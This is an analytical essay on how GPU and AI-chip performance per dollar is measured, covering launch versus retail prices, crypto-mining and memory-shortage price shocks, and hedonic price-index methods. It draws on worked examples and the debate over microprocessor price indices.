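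Many data-centre chips have no official launch price. Their buyers are mostly large companies and authorised distributors that negotiate bulk deals, and Nvidia usually announces no retail price for its top models. Del Sozzo et al. call the release price of such a chip more of a theoretical notion than a published number, and they had to drop a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis. The prices that remain are often outsiders' estimates. The B200's reported price, for example, ranges from $30,000 to $40,000. In a line fitted to five flagships (the P100, V100, A100, H100 and B200), performance per dollar grows 41% a year if the B200 is priced at $40,000 and 45% if it is priced at $30,000.

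One remedy is to price the server instead of the chip. For its 2024 series on leading data-centre hardware, Epoch AI divided the release price of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX server by eight. The resulting price per GPU includes the networking and other parts that a buyer needs anyway, but a change in the cost of ordinary memory or processors could be mistaken for a change in the price of AI compute. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of the consumer index, which gives a different real growth rate whenever the two indices diverge.

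A shortage can still distort a trend fitted to launch prices if a maker sets a launch price while it lasts. If Nvidia had added a 50% scarcity premium to the launch price of the last of those five flagships, the fitted growth would fall from 41% to 36% a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 2.0 to 2.3 years. A retail series would show the price falling once supply recovered, but a launch-price series keeps the premium on that chip permanently, and only later chips at normal prices can dilute it. New flagships arrive only about every two years, so this can take much longer than the shortage. Launch prices alone also can't show whether a chip is more expensive because of scarcity, a lasting rise in the maker's margin, or more silicon and memory.

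A large sample of chips can average out such errors less well than its size suggests. Chips of one generation share an architecture and usually a pricing policy, so a premium on one likely comes with a premium on the others. Standard errors that treat each model as independent will then be too small. Del Sozzo et al.'s 102 GPUs come from twelve designs. Kepler (2012) and Ampere (2020) each supply at least fourteen models, while the newest, Blackwell Ultra, supplies one. The sample also includes the H20, the export version for China, which offers about a fifth of the B300's processing performance per dollar. Epoch AI's 2022 study merged versions of a product with the same specifications, but it still counted many related cards.

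## Retail and resale prices during mining booms and shortages

Unlike a launch price, retail and resale prices include the discounts and markups that follow a graphics card's release. They also reflect upheavals in the consumer market for these cards, which since 2017 has gone through two cryptocurrency mining booms and a shortage of memory chips.

### Why miners bought graphics cards

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments on many computers instead of at one bank. Bitcoin and, until 2022, Ethereum used a contest called proof of work to decide who could add the next entries. Miners' computers raced to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner received new coins. Ethereum ran a contest about every 13 seconds. A miner's chance of winning equalled its share of the network's hashrate, the number of guesses made per second. Many miners joined pools that split the winnings in proportion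 to hashrate. A graphics card's income therefore depended on its hashrate and the price of Ether, Ethereum's coin.

Purpose-built chips began displacing graphics cards in Bitcoin mining in 2013. Ethereum's miners kept using graphics cards, and Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, attributes this to the heavy memory use of Ethereum's mining puzzle. Graphics cards suited the puzzle because their processors are closely connected to fast memory chips. Ether's price rose from $240 to $4,000 in the year to May 2021, and miners bought cards in bulk.

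Nobody counted miners' purchases directly, so Jon Peddie Research estimates them from the attach rate, the number of graphics cards shipped for each PC shipped. Dedicated miners buy cards without buying PCs, so the firm attributes any excess over the normal attach rate to mining. The rate was about 34% in 2014, reached as much as 70% in the boom of 2016 to 2018, fell to 25%, and rose to 50% by 2021. By this method, miners and speculators bought a quarter of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or about 700,000.

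According to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*, the consultancy Bitpro estimated that miners spent $15 billion on GPUs over a year and a half. At the average 2021 card price of $1,056, which the boom had inflated, that would buy 14.2 million cards, or 2.4 million a quarter. This is more than three times Peddie's figure.

The second boom faded before Ether mining stopped. Gordon (2022), in *The crash in crypto prices may be good news*, reported that an index of GPU prices fell 40% between December 2021 and April 2022, and another 15% in May as miners sold their cards. By mid-June Ether had fallen 72% since the start of the year. On 14 September 2022 Ethereum completed the Merge, a long-planned switch from mining to proof of stake, which selects participants according to the coins they have pledged. According to *GPU Prices leading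 up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), about 20 million GPUs had been mining Ether until then, and they could not profitably mine other coins.

### Launch and retail prices from 2011 to 2020

The retail price series that AI Impacts published in 2020 covers the first of these booms. The group collected 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking website whose prices seem to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. It matched each card to its peak speed, converted the prices to 2019 dollars and fitted a line to the cheapest computation in each ten-day period.

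Dropping the cheapest 5% of offers in each period is a crude way to keep one-off bargains out of the line. The data average about 120 prices per ten days, so the filter removes around six and the line follows roughly the seventh-cheapest offer. The filter also counts offers rather than cards, so a shop clearing a warehouse counts the same as a private seller with one spare card.

| Prices used (32-bit performance) | Years for a tenfold fall | Equivalent doubling time of performance per dollar |
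|---|---|---|
| Launch prices, late 2007 to early 2020 | 12.5 | 3.8 years |
| Launch prices, 2011 to 2019 | 13.5 | 4.1 years |
| Passmark retail prices, 2011 to early 2020 | 17 | 5.1 years |
| Passmark retail prices, 2011 to 2016 | 16 | 4.8 years |

All four are slower than Epoch AI's 2022 launch-price trend of 2.5 years, partly because AI Impacts tracked only the cheapest computation.

AI Impacts found that retail prices fell more slowly than launch prices, although retail prices should fall faster if old cards keep getting cheaper. Most of the difference comes from the starting point. In early 2011 the best retail offer, a Radeon HD 5850 that had launched at $259 and was selling for $185, cost about a quarter less per FLOP/s than the best launch price. The two fitted rates imply that this advantage had almost vanished by 2020. Discounts on older cards therefore seem to have shrunk over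 the decade, which a launch-price series can't show. The mining boom contributed little to the difference, since the retail trend was already slow before it. Projected over ten years, the launch prices for 2011 to 2019 imply 5.5 times as much computation per dollar and the retail prices 3.9 times.

The choice of retail source affected the estimated trend more than the boom did. AI Impacts also had a larger dataset, 319,147 prices from price-comparison sites between 2013 and 2018, which gave a tenfold fall in about 12 years. AI Impacts had good reason to distrust this dataset, because it contains sales dated 2014 of a card released in 2016. Still, the gap between 12 and 17 years is five times the gap between the retail trends with and without the boom.

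The retail price of 16-bit performance fell 21% a year from 2015 to early 2020, or tenfold in about ten years. For 2015 and 2016 alone, the study gives two incompatible figures, 14% a year and tenfold in about 8 years, so it is impossible to tell how the boom affected this trend. Measured progress slowed once the boom years were included if the 8-year figure is correct, but sped up if the 14% figure is correct.

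### Which cards miners bid up

An average over hundreds of cards hides how a boom affects individual models. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) tracks the prices of four models from 3 June to 1 September 2021. Shops had been almost continuously sold out of Nvidia's RTX 3000 cards since their launch in late 2020, so Wilson used prices from StockX, a resale site. StockX handles only unused cards, takes custody of each one before shipping it, and posts bids and asks, which makes its prices cleaner than eBay's.

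| Card | Launch price | Average StockX price | StockX price as a share of launch price | Launch price per unit of hashrate | StockX price per unit of hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 257% | $6.63 | $17.05 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 238% | $7.14 | $16.97 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 221% | $8.08 | $17.85 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | 154% | $12.37 | $19.05 |

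The resale market repriced the cards by mining speed. The less a card had cost at launch per unit of hashrate (a million guesses per second), the larger its resale markup. At launch prices, a unit of hashrate cost 87% more on the RTX 3090 than on the RTX 3060 Ti. At StockX prices, the largest gap between any two cards was 12%.

Wilson explains the pattern with a model of the marginal buyer, the person whose bid sets the price of the last card sold. If that buyer is a miner, competition pushes the card's price up until mining only just breaks even:

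C = a × H × E × T

Here C is the price of the card, H its hashrate, E the price of Ether, T the time the miner expects to run the card, and a the amount of Ether earned per unit of hashrate in each period. Dividing both sides by H gives a price per unit of hashrate of a × E × T, which should be the same for every card whose marginal buyer is a miner and should rise and fall with the price of Ether. If the marginal buyer is a gamer or a video editor who values the card at B, more than mining would return, then C = B. Such a card costs more per unit of hashrate than a miner would pay, and the price of Ether has no effect on its price.

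The StockX prices fit both predictions. The RTX 3080 and 3060 Ti were significantly cheaper per unit of hashrate than the RTX 3070 and 3090. Their daily prices also tracked the price of Ether, with a 1% rise in Ether associated with a 0.22% rise for the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti. For the RTX 3070 and 3090, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

The model overestimates the size of the response. Since C is proportional to E, it predicts that a 1% rise in Ether's price will raise the card's price by 1%, about five times what Wilson measured. Including electricity costs, which the model leaves out, would make the predicted response larger still. One likely reason for the gap is that a is not constant. Miners share the reward, so when a higher Ether price draws more cards into mining, each unit of hashrate earns less. Daily resale prices may also react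 slowly. Changes in Ether's price explained only 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price and 3% in the RTX 3060 Ti's.

The contrast between the cards is also less certain than the significance tests suggest. The estimate for the RTX 3080 (0.22) exceeds that for the RTX 3090 (0.08) by only about 1.4 standard errors if the two are treated as independent. When Wilson extended the data to December 2021, the RTX 3080's response fell to 0.15% and the RTX 3060 Ti's disappeared. He links this to the approaching end of mining, which shortens T in the model. Price levels are firmer evidence, because the markups in the table are far too large to be noise.

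Markups of this size can distort even a long series. By the slope-error formula, a true doubling time of 2.5 years would appear as 2.9 years in a ten-year retail series that ended with a year of doubled prices.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Unlike the mining booms, which raised demand for cards, the shock that began in late 2025 raised the cost of making them. Memory is the most expensive part of a graphics card after the processor. The price of DDR5, the standard memory for PCs, more than quadrupled between November 2025 and July 2026.

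TechSpot's *GPU Pricing Update* (2026) began a series of surveys that record the lowest in-stock price of each new graphics card model in ten countries. Its baseline is November 2025, when most cards sold at or near their launch prices. TechRadar (2026) reported an average rise of 15% by February. Prices then barely moved for months, and in July TechSpot (2026) found cards on average 16% above launch price after adjusting for local taxes and exchange rates. Shops were still selling stock they had bought months earlier, which lasted longer because high prices had slowed sales.

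When shops restocked, prices rose by 15% in August, 7% in September and 10% in October, a total of 35% in three months according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). By late October, the cheapest new RTX 5090 in the United States cost $9,400, up from $1,999 at launch, according to 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026). The other cards averaged 44% above launch price across the ten countries. In *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, Hively (2026) expected no relief in November.

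American prices from the August survey by TechSpot (2026) show how closely the increases followed memory:

| Card | Memory | Launch price | Cheapest in stock, August 2026 | Increase | Increase per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $450 | $151 | $19 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $379 | $500 | $121 | $15 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $730 | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $800 | $251 | $21 |
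| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $749 | $1,050 | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $1,550 | $551 | $34 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $4,900 | $2,901 | $91 |

Five of the seven cards rose by $15 to $21 per gigabyte of memory. TechSpot had earlier estimated that a tripling of graphics-memory prices would add at least $250 to Nvidia's 16 GB cards and roughly $200 to its 12 GB cards, close to what happened. The RTX 5080 and 5090 rose by much more per gigabyte. At $20 a gigabyte, memory would account for about $640 of the RTX 5090's increase, leaving some $2,300 unexplained. TechSpot attributes the card's price largely to its AI performance and its 32 GB of memory, so the unexplained part looks like a scarcity premium caused by demand. Makers may also have widened their margins. In Tom's Hardware's *PC Partner warns of rising GPU prices and budget card shortages*, an analyst suggested that they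 were raising prices by more than memory costs had risen.

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti share a processor and differ in memory, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on how memory affects price. In the United States, the 16 GB version cost $60 more than the 8 GB version in November 2025 and $230 more in August 2026, although its peak speed had not changed. Across the ten countries, the 8 GB card was 14% above its launch price and the 16 GB card was 53% above. A trend fitted to the cheapest FLOP/s would use the 8 GB card, and so would understate the price increase for buyers who need the larger memory to hold a language model's weights.

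Mining and the memory shortage raised the prices of different cards. Miners bid up the cards with the cheapest hashrate, so the boom affected a price series of best-value cards. The memory shortage raised dollar prices most on cards with a lot of memory, so a similar series is only partly affected. Resale prices in 2021 responded to the price of Ether within the day, but shops in 2026 took about eight months to pass on most of the rise in memory costs. A retail price series ending in July 2026 would therefore show only a small shock, and dating the shock from retail prices would put its start too late.

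Both episodes had mixed causes. Peddie noted in 2021 that some card components had become as much as 70% more expensive since the start of that year, and the pandemic had disrupted supply chains. He still judged that bots, speculators and miners caused most of the price rise, and he argued that the extra money went to resellers and distributors, not to Nvidia or AMD.

When mining became unprofitable in 2022, miners sold their cards second-hand, and the head of the component maker Corsair predicted that prices would soon fall below launch levels. A price series that covers a mining boom and its aftermath may therefore contain a markup followed by a discount. A memory shortage leaves no comparable surplus of unwanted cards, and in September 2026 used cards were also becoming more expensive. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) reported a 5.7% increase over six weeks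 of tracking, with the RTX 5080 up 27%.

### What retail prices leave out

Retail price data come closest to showing what a student, a gamer or a small laboratory paid on a given day. They measure the whole market much less well because they do not include quantities, so a price at which a shop sold thousands of cards counts the same as one at which it sold two. This matters more during a shortage, when the cheapest listings run out first and the more expensive ones stay up.

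The results also depend on which price the analyst records. TechSpot's cheapest American offers rose 33% for the RTX 5070 and 32% for the RTX 5060 between July and August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 50-series GPU prices spike as much as 39%* used the median listing at one retailer, Newegg, and found rises of 36% and 27% that summer. Differences between countries can be larger. In October the lowest price of an RTX 5050 rose 35% in the United States but only slightly in most of the other countries surveyed. The American price was 68% above its launch level, compared with an average of 41% across all ten countries. AI Impacts suspected that its Passmark prices came only from American sites.

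Passmark's price series can change even when no seller changes a price. Its sources include both ordinary shops and eBay, where Peddie found cards at about twice the retail price in 2021, so the series jumps if a shop sells out and the next recorded price comes from a reseller. AI Impacts also could not tell whether Passmark collected prices at regular intervals or recorded only large changes. Recording only large changes would give periods of volatile prices too much weight in the fitted line.

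The most serious gap in retail and resale data is the prices paid by the companies that buy most AI compute. AI Impacts did not know how closely its prices matched bulk-order prices, and data-centre chips rarely appear on consumer sites. If resellers and speculators collected most of the markup in 2021, companies with direct contracts may have avoided much of it.

The memory shortage also affects the price of data-centre chips, but by a smaller proportion than that of consumer cards. If the $2,900 of memory in a B200 doubled in cost and Nvidia passed on the full increase, the chip's price of $30,000 to $40,000 would rise by 7% to 10%. By August 2026, the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti was selling in American shops for 70% more than its launch price.

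## How price indices hold quality constant

The two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti differ only in memory, so a shopper can see what the extra memory costs. Most products differ in several ways at once, and the range on sale changes every year. Government statisticians face this problem when they measure inflation in computers or phones, because part of any price change reflects a change in what the buyer gets. Analysts can apply their methods to AI chips, and plain FLOP/s per dollar is a special case of one of them.

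### The matched-model index

A matched-model index compares only the products on sale in both periods. A common version divides each product's second price by its first and takes the geometric mean of the ratios:

ln I = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ₂ / pᵢ₁)

Here n is the number of matched products, and pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ are the prices of product i in the two periods. Quality stays constant because the index compares each product with itself.

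A matched-model index leaves out products that enter or leave the market. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, point out that if sellers never reprice existing products, as was mostly true of Intel's processors in the 2010s, the index stays flat however cheap or good the new products are.

Where sellers do change prices, the matched-model index tends to be too high. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, explains that products usually disappear because better ones have made them obsolete, so their value was falling fastest. The index has no second price for them, so it averages only over the products that held their value best. About 85% of personal computers left the sample each year. From 1995 to 1999 the matched-model index barely moved, while an index that allowed for quality fell 15% to 19% a year.

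The same gap appears in the fees that companies charge for using their language models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. They fell 7% a year on a matched-model index and about 40% a year after adjustment for the models' capability. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the adjusted decline came in two months when new models arrived and the prices of existing models hardly moved.

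### The hedonic regression

To include new products, an analyst needs an estimate of what their extra quality is worth. A hedonic regression supplies one by relating price to measurable characteristics across many products. In the time-dummy form, the analyst pools two periods and fits

ln p = α + βX + δD + ε

Here p is a chip's price, X is the logarithm of its performance, D is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, and ε is the part of the price that the regression doesn't explain. If the regression includes several characteristics, each has its own X and β. The coefficient β is roughly the percentage by which price rises when performance rises 1%. The coefficient δ is the difference in log price between the two periods for chips of equal performance, so exp(δ) − 1 is the quality-adjusted price change.

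Least squares makes the unexplained parts average zero in each period, which gives a simple way to calculate δ:

δ = (change in average ln p) − β × (change in average X)

In Zhu's data, the average log price of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year, but their gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell 0.51 a year, which is a 40% annual decline in price.

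### A worked example

Suppose in year 1 the market offers a chip of performance 1 at $100 and one of performance 2 at $200. In year 2, makers introduce a chip of performance 2 at $120 and one of performance 4 at $240. The old $200 chip stays on the price list, although $120 now buys the same performance.

The matched-model index uses only the $200 chip, the one product listed in both years. Its price hasn't changed, so the index shows no change.

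We first run the time-dummy regression without the stale $200 listing in year 2. In each year, a chip with twice the performance costs twice as much, so β is 1. The average log price rises by 0.182 and the average log performance by 0.693, so δ = 0.182 − 0.693 = −0.511, which is a 40% fall in the quality-adjusted price.

With the stale listing included, year 2 has two chips of performance 2, at $120 and $200, and one of performance 4 at $240. The high price on the old chip makes extra performance look cheaper, and the fitted β drops to 0.79. The average log price rises by 0.237 and the average log performance by 0.578, so δ = 0.237 − 0.79 × 0.578 = −0.219. The measured fall is only 20%, although the stale listing doesn't change the best offers available to buyers.

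The American producer price index for microprocessors, which uses a time-dummy regression, guards against this by excluding chips more than 15 months old. A similar rule would help here, but it would throw away good data if customers were still buying the old chip at its listed price.

### Imputation and plain performance per dollar

Unlike the time-dummy regression, hedonic imputation does not assume that β is the same in both periods. The analyst fits a separate regression for each period, uses both to predict the price of each chip in a chosen set, and averages the predicted price changes.

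With the stale listing included, the year 1 regression predicts prices of $100, $200 and $400 for chips of performance 1, 2 and 4, and the year 2 regression predicts $100, $155 and $240. The predicted price is unchanged for the smallest chip and 40% lower for the largest, so the average fall depends on which chips are included. Statisticians often calculate the average once for the first period's products and once for the second's, then take the mean of the two, which here is a fall of 21%.

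| Method | Price change with the old chip still listed | Price change with the old chip removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 0% | no chip to compare |
| Time-dummy regression | −20% | −40% |
| Imputation, averaged over year 1 chips | −12% | −40% |
| Imputation, averaged over year 2 chips | −29% | −40% |
| Average price per unit of performance | −29% | −40% |

Silver and Heravi (2006), in *The Difference Between Hedonic Imputation Indexes and Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes*, worked out when the two methods disagree. The gap between them is the product of two terms, one for the change in the coefficients and one that depends on the change in the products' average characteristics. The methods agree if either term is close to zero, and Silver and Heravi recommend imputation if both are large. They cite tests on desktop computers from 1987 to 1999 in which the coefficients differed significantly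 between neighbouring years in all but one comparison. Both terms are probably large for AI chips, since their characteristics change a lot with each generation.

The last row of the table is the inverse of ordinary performance per dollar. It is equivalent to a time-dummy regression with one characteristic and β fixed at 1, so it assumes that price rises in proportion to performance. Triplett, in *Performance Measures for Computers*, shows why economists resist this assumption. Suppose a computer costs $400,000 and its successor, which is 1.5 times as powerful, costs $600,000. Price per unit of performance hasn't changed. But if buyers value the extra performance at only 70% of the old machine's price per unit, the new machine is worth 1.35 times as much as the old one, and its quality-adjusted price has risen 11% (600 / (400 × 1.35) = 1.11). When large machines are cheaper per unit of performance,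 a shift towards them looks like technical progress even if no machine has become cheaper.

The assumption that price is proportional to speed is easier to defend for AI chips than it was for early mainframes, because a developer can often split the work among many chips. Two chips are nearly as good as one chip twice as fast if they can exchange data quickly enough. If β is well above or below 1, buyers must be paying for something besides raw speed.

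### Shortages that raise every price

A hedonic regression compares chips with the same characteristics, so it removes most of a composition effect, such as the rise in the average price when the smallest graphics cards sell out first.

Holding quality constant can't remove a scarcity premium that applies to every chip. In the worked example without the stale listing, if a shortage adds 50% to both year 2 prices, they become $180 and $360. The estimate of β is still 1, but the quality-adjusted price falls 10% instead of 40%. If the premium vanishes in year 3, the index falls by a third even though no new chip has come onto the market.

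These figures are right for a price index but misleading as a measure of the technology trend. Buyers in year 2 got only 11% more performance per dollar than in year 1, and a statistician needs that figure to work out how much computing a company's spending bought. But a 10% yearly fall implies that performance per dollar doubles every 6.6 years, while the underlying 40% fall implies that it doubles every 1.4 years.

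The reason is that, as Pakes shows, the predicted price of a product is its expected marginal cost plus its expected markup, given its characteristics. The markup depends on rival products, buyers' preferences and who owns the competing firms, and the regression can't separate it from cost. Adding a dummy variable for the shortage doesn't help when the shortage covers the whole second period, because that variable would equal D for every chip. An analyst needs either data from other years and an assumption about the trend that connects them, or evidence on production costs.

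### Shocks to one characteristic

Other shocks, such as the memory shortage, raise the value of one characteristic and so change its coefficient. According to TechRadar, the price of the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory, had risen 31% by February 2026, about twice the average rise for graphics cards.

The 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti cost 13% more than the 8 GB version at launch and 46% more in American shops in August 2026, so the implied coefficient on log memory rose from 0.18 to 0.55. A time-dummy regression on the two cards' launch and August prices has to use a single memory coefficient for both dates, and it gives a price increase of 50%. The 8 GB card actually rose 32% and the 16 GB card 70%. Imputation would give these two increases separately.

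A coefficient inflated by a shortage also distorts comparisons with later products. If the next card has the same speed and price but twice the memory, its quality-adjusted price is 12% lower at the launch coefficient and 32% lower at the August 2026 coefficient. The same engineering change counts for nearly three times as much because memory was scarce.

Mining also changed the coefficient on hashrate. Regressing log launch price on log hashrate across Wilson's four graphics cards gives a β of about 1.6, so a card with twice the hashrate cost about three times as much. Using average resale prices during the boom instead gives a β of about 1.1, though four cards are too few for a precise estimate.

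AI developers don't need hashrate, so a regression meant for AI chips would normally omit it. The coefficients of characteristics that help with mining, such as memory bandwidth, would then partly reflect the value of hashrate, as would δ. A rise in the price of Ether could therefore make AI computing appear to become more expensive, or memory bandwidth more valuable.

### What a regression for AI chips needs

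The most important characteristic for AI work is throughput at 16 bits or below. Including one format in the regression is usually enough, because 8-bit speed is normally double 16-bit speed and the regression couldn't separate their effects on price. Some chips are exceptions, such as Nvidia's B300, whose 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed.

The choice of number format affects the result even when every format ranks the chips in the same order, because a hedonic index depends on the size of the gaps between chips as well as on their ranking. The H100's sixfold lead over the P100 on ordinary 32-bit numbers becomes about 50-fold on 16-bit numbers with tensor cores. Zhu found a similar effect when testing the measure of model capability. Removing six benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated price decline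 in the simplest version of the index shrank from 59% a year to 32%.

The regression also needs to include memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of a chip's links to other chips, called interconnect. Nvidia's A800, for example, was an A100 with slower links, made to comply with American export rules. Without interconnect, the regression would treat the two as the same product. Power consumption matters because the buyer pays for electricity and cooling.

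Some valuable characteristics are harder to measure. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's on 16-bit numbers, but doubted that this would persuade many buyers to switch, partly because Nvidia's software is better. A regression that covers both makers therefore needs a dummy variable for the maker, or it will attribute the value of the software to the hardware. *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, a study of consumer goods, presents hedonic methods that also estimate the changing value of unobserved characteristics. These methods need price and quantity records for individual products, which chip makers don't publish.

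The larger problem is that there are so few AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues have launch prices for 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs over 19 calendar years, or fewer than four a year. A time-dummy regression on two neighbouring years would use about seven chips to estimate seven numbers: α, δ, and coefficients for throughput, memory size, memory bandwidth, interconnect and power. It would fit almost any prices perfectly, so its estimate of the trend would be unreliable.

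The characteristics also tend to move together. Across the whole line, memory size and memory bandwidth both grew 23% a year, so their separate effects on price are hard to distinguish. The effect of rated power is hard to estimate because it varies little, with 60 of the 102 GPUs rated between 200 and 300 watts.

Adams and Sawyer tested how such methods perform on small samples by simulating prices that resembled those of Intel processors in late 2017. Each simulated sample had 183 prices, far more than two years of AI chips would provide. The time-dummy regression had the smallest typical error of the hedonic methods they tried, 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for the more flexible ones. Its error was more than half the quarterly price change of about 2% that the methods were trying to detect. A version with extra terms for entering and departing products was more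 accurate than the basic regression only above about 500 observations.

For AI chips, an analyst therefore has to pool data from many years, use fewer characteristics, or both. Pooling holds each coefficient constant over periods in which it probably changed. In Zhu's data on AI services, the coefficient on capability halved in about a year and a half. Dropping characteristics makes the index more like FLOP/s per dollar, which assumes that only speed affects the price.

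## Hedonic indices tested on microprocessors and cloud servers

Economists have tested these methods most thoroughly on microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers. Until 2015, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index (PPI), which tracks the prices American producers receive, included a matched-model index for microprocessors. By the Bureau's figures, the microprocessor index fell 38% a year from 2000 to 2009 and 4.2% a year from 2010 to 2014. A price halves in 1.4 years at the first rate and in 16 years at the second.

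### Static pricing at Intel

Chips kept improving while the index flattened. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, point out that Intel, the dominant maker, shrank the smallest features on its chips by 30% about every two years until 2014. Scores on a standard test of throughput rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013.

In the early 2000s, Intel cut the price of an existing chip when a better one came out, but it later did so less often. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60% of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of later ones.

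The old practice suited a matched-model index, because a new chip's value showed up as a lower price on the old one. Static pricing removes that signal. In eleven consecutive quarterly comparisons from 2015 to early 2018, Adams and Sawyer found no price changes on desktop chips that stayed on sale from one quarter to the next. In 2017 Intel replaced its i5-6400 with the faster i5-7400 at the same price of $182, so a matched-model index would show no change.

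Adams and Sawyer's data also give a rough idea of what such an index misses. For Intel chips listed at $200 to $299, the average score on PassMark, a general test of processor speed, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, so a buyer with a fixed budget got about 11% more performance each year.

### One benchmark or nine characteristics

Byrne and colleagues replaced the matched-model index with a time-dummy regression that used only the list prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale. They left out later prices because they could not tell why Intel's list prices had stopped moving. Intel might have stopped cutting prices in order to earn more from older chips, or it might have kept giving large customers growing discounts that never appeared on the list. In either case, an old chip's list price is a poor guide because few customers buy the chip at that price. Early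 prices avoid the problem as long as the discount on new chips stays a constant proportion of the list price.

They also measured quality with a single number, the chip's score on a set of test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). They argued that buyers pay for the work a chip does, while technical specifications describe only how the chip does it. Clock speed, the rate at which a chip steps through its instructions, had tracked performance closely until 2004, when heat stopped it from rising. Intel then improved performance in other ways, such as putting several processing units, called cores, on one chip. A regression that relies on clock speed can miss those gains.

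With these choices, quality-adjusted prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% a year in the PPI. When Byrne and colleagues controlled for technical characteristics instead, the price decline slowed sharply after 2004, much as it did in the PPI.

Economists at the Bureau replied in 2018. They rebuilt the regression from Intel's public price lists, again using only early prices, and found that prices fell 45% a year. They then changed the characteristics used in the regression.

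| Characteristics in the regression, 2009–2013 | Yearly price fall | Time for price to halve | Share of price differences explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score for running one program | 45% | 1.2 years | 0.65 |
| SPEC score for running many programs at once | 30% | 1.9 years | 0.84 |
| Both scores and seven technical characteristics | 9% | 7.5 years | 0.96 |
| Average over all 512 subsets of the nine | 14% | 4.5 years | – |
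| Official matched-model index | 7% | 10 years | – |

The gap between 45% and 30% arises because the one-program score depends mostly on a single core, while Intel charges more for chips with more cores. Three of its chips had almost identical one-program scores of 73, 71 and 72, but sold for $117, $339 and $999. Their scores for running many programs at once were 132, 183 and 328. When the regression includes only the one-program score, tiny differences in speed correspond to large differences in price, and the estimated β is about 2.9. A chip that is 10% faster at the same price then counts as a 24% price cut. With the many-program score, β is about 1.6 and the same improvement counts as a 14% cut.

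This is a strong objection to the 45% figure, and so to the 42% that it replicates. But the regression with nine characteristics has its own problem, because it assigns almost no value to better internal design, which was a main source of progress after clock speeds stalled. Its coefficient on the one-program score is negative in every pair of years, between −1.4 and −2.4, while its coefficient on the many-program score is positive. If Intel improved a chip's internal design so that both scores rose 10% and nothing else changed, the chip's predicted price would rise 7% in the first pair of years and fall by 1% to 3% in each of the other three.

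The Bureau's economists pointed out that the longer regression explains prices much better than the single-benchmark version, which statistical tests reject in every pair of years. Those tests show that the extra characteristics help explain price differences between chips at a given time, but not that the regression correctly values improvements from one year to the next, as a price index requires.

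The 14% average is not a best estimate either. The 512 regressions cover every possible subset of the nine characteristics, so a quarter of them contain neither benchmark. Their results range from a 45% yearly fall to a rise of nearly 8%.

Byrne and colleagues made one argument that doesn't depend on a regression. Among chips with SPEC scores, the average list price of new models fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no slowdown towards the end, while the new models also got faster. Prices at constant quality must therefore have fallen by more than 11% a year, which makes 9% a year look too low, at least for the chips in their sample.

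For its own index, the Bureau fits a regression to each pair of neighbouring quarters. It always includes the PassMark score, which is higher for chips with many cores, and chooses the other characteristics by cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. By this method, prices fell about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. Other combinations of characteristics gave falls of between 9% and 17%, a far narrower range than the 512 regressions had produced. The Bureau adopted the method for desktop processors in January 2018. Its economists calculated that with this method the microprocessor PPI would have fallen 39% from January 2009 to March 2015 instead of 31%. They adjusted only desktop chips, so a correction covering all chips would probably have been larger.

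### Omitted characteristics

The economist Kenneth Flamm sided with the Bureau in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), giving three reasons to include a chip's technical characteristics in the regression even when a good benchmark is available. First, they affect the cost of making the chip as well as its performance, and the regression has to account for both. Second, they explain about 99% of the differences in benchmark scores between processors, though each characteristic matters more for some benchmarks than others. Third, buyers' software changes over the years, so a fixed benchmark gradually stops matching what they run.

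Flamm simulated a processor market with a known price decline to show the danger of leaving characteristics out of a regression. His processors differ in clock rate, in design and in whether they have a "turbo" feature. Between two periods, clock rates rise by 500 units and every chip becomes $10 cheaper at constant characteristics. A regression on all the characteristics recovers the $10 decline, but a regression on clock rate alone estimates a decline of about $75, roughly 7.5 times the true figure.

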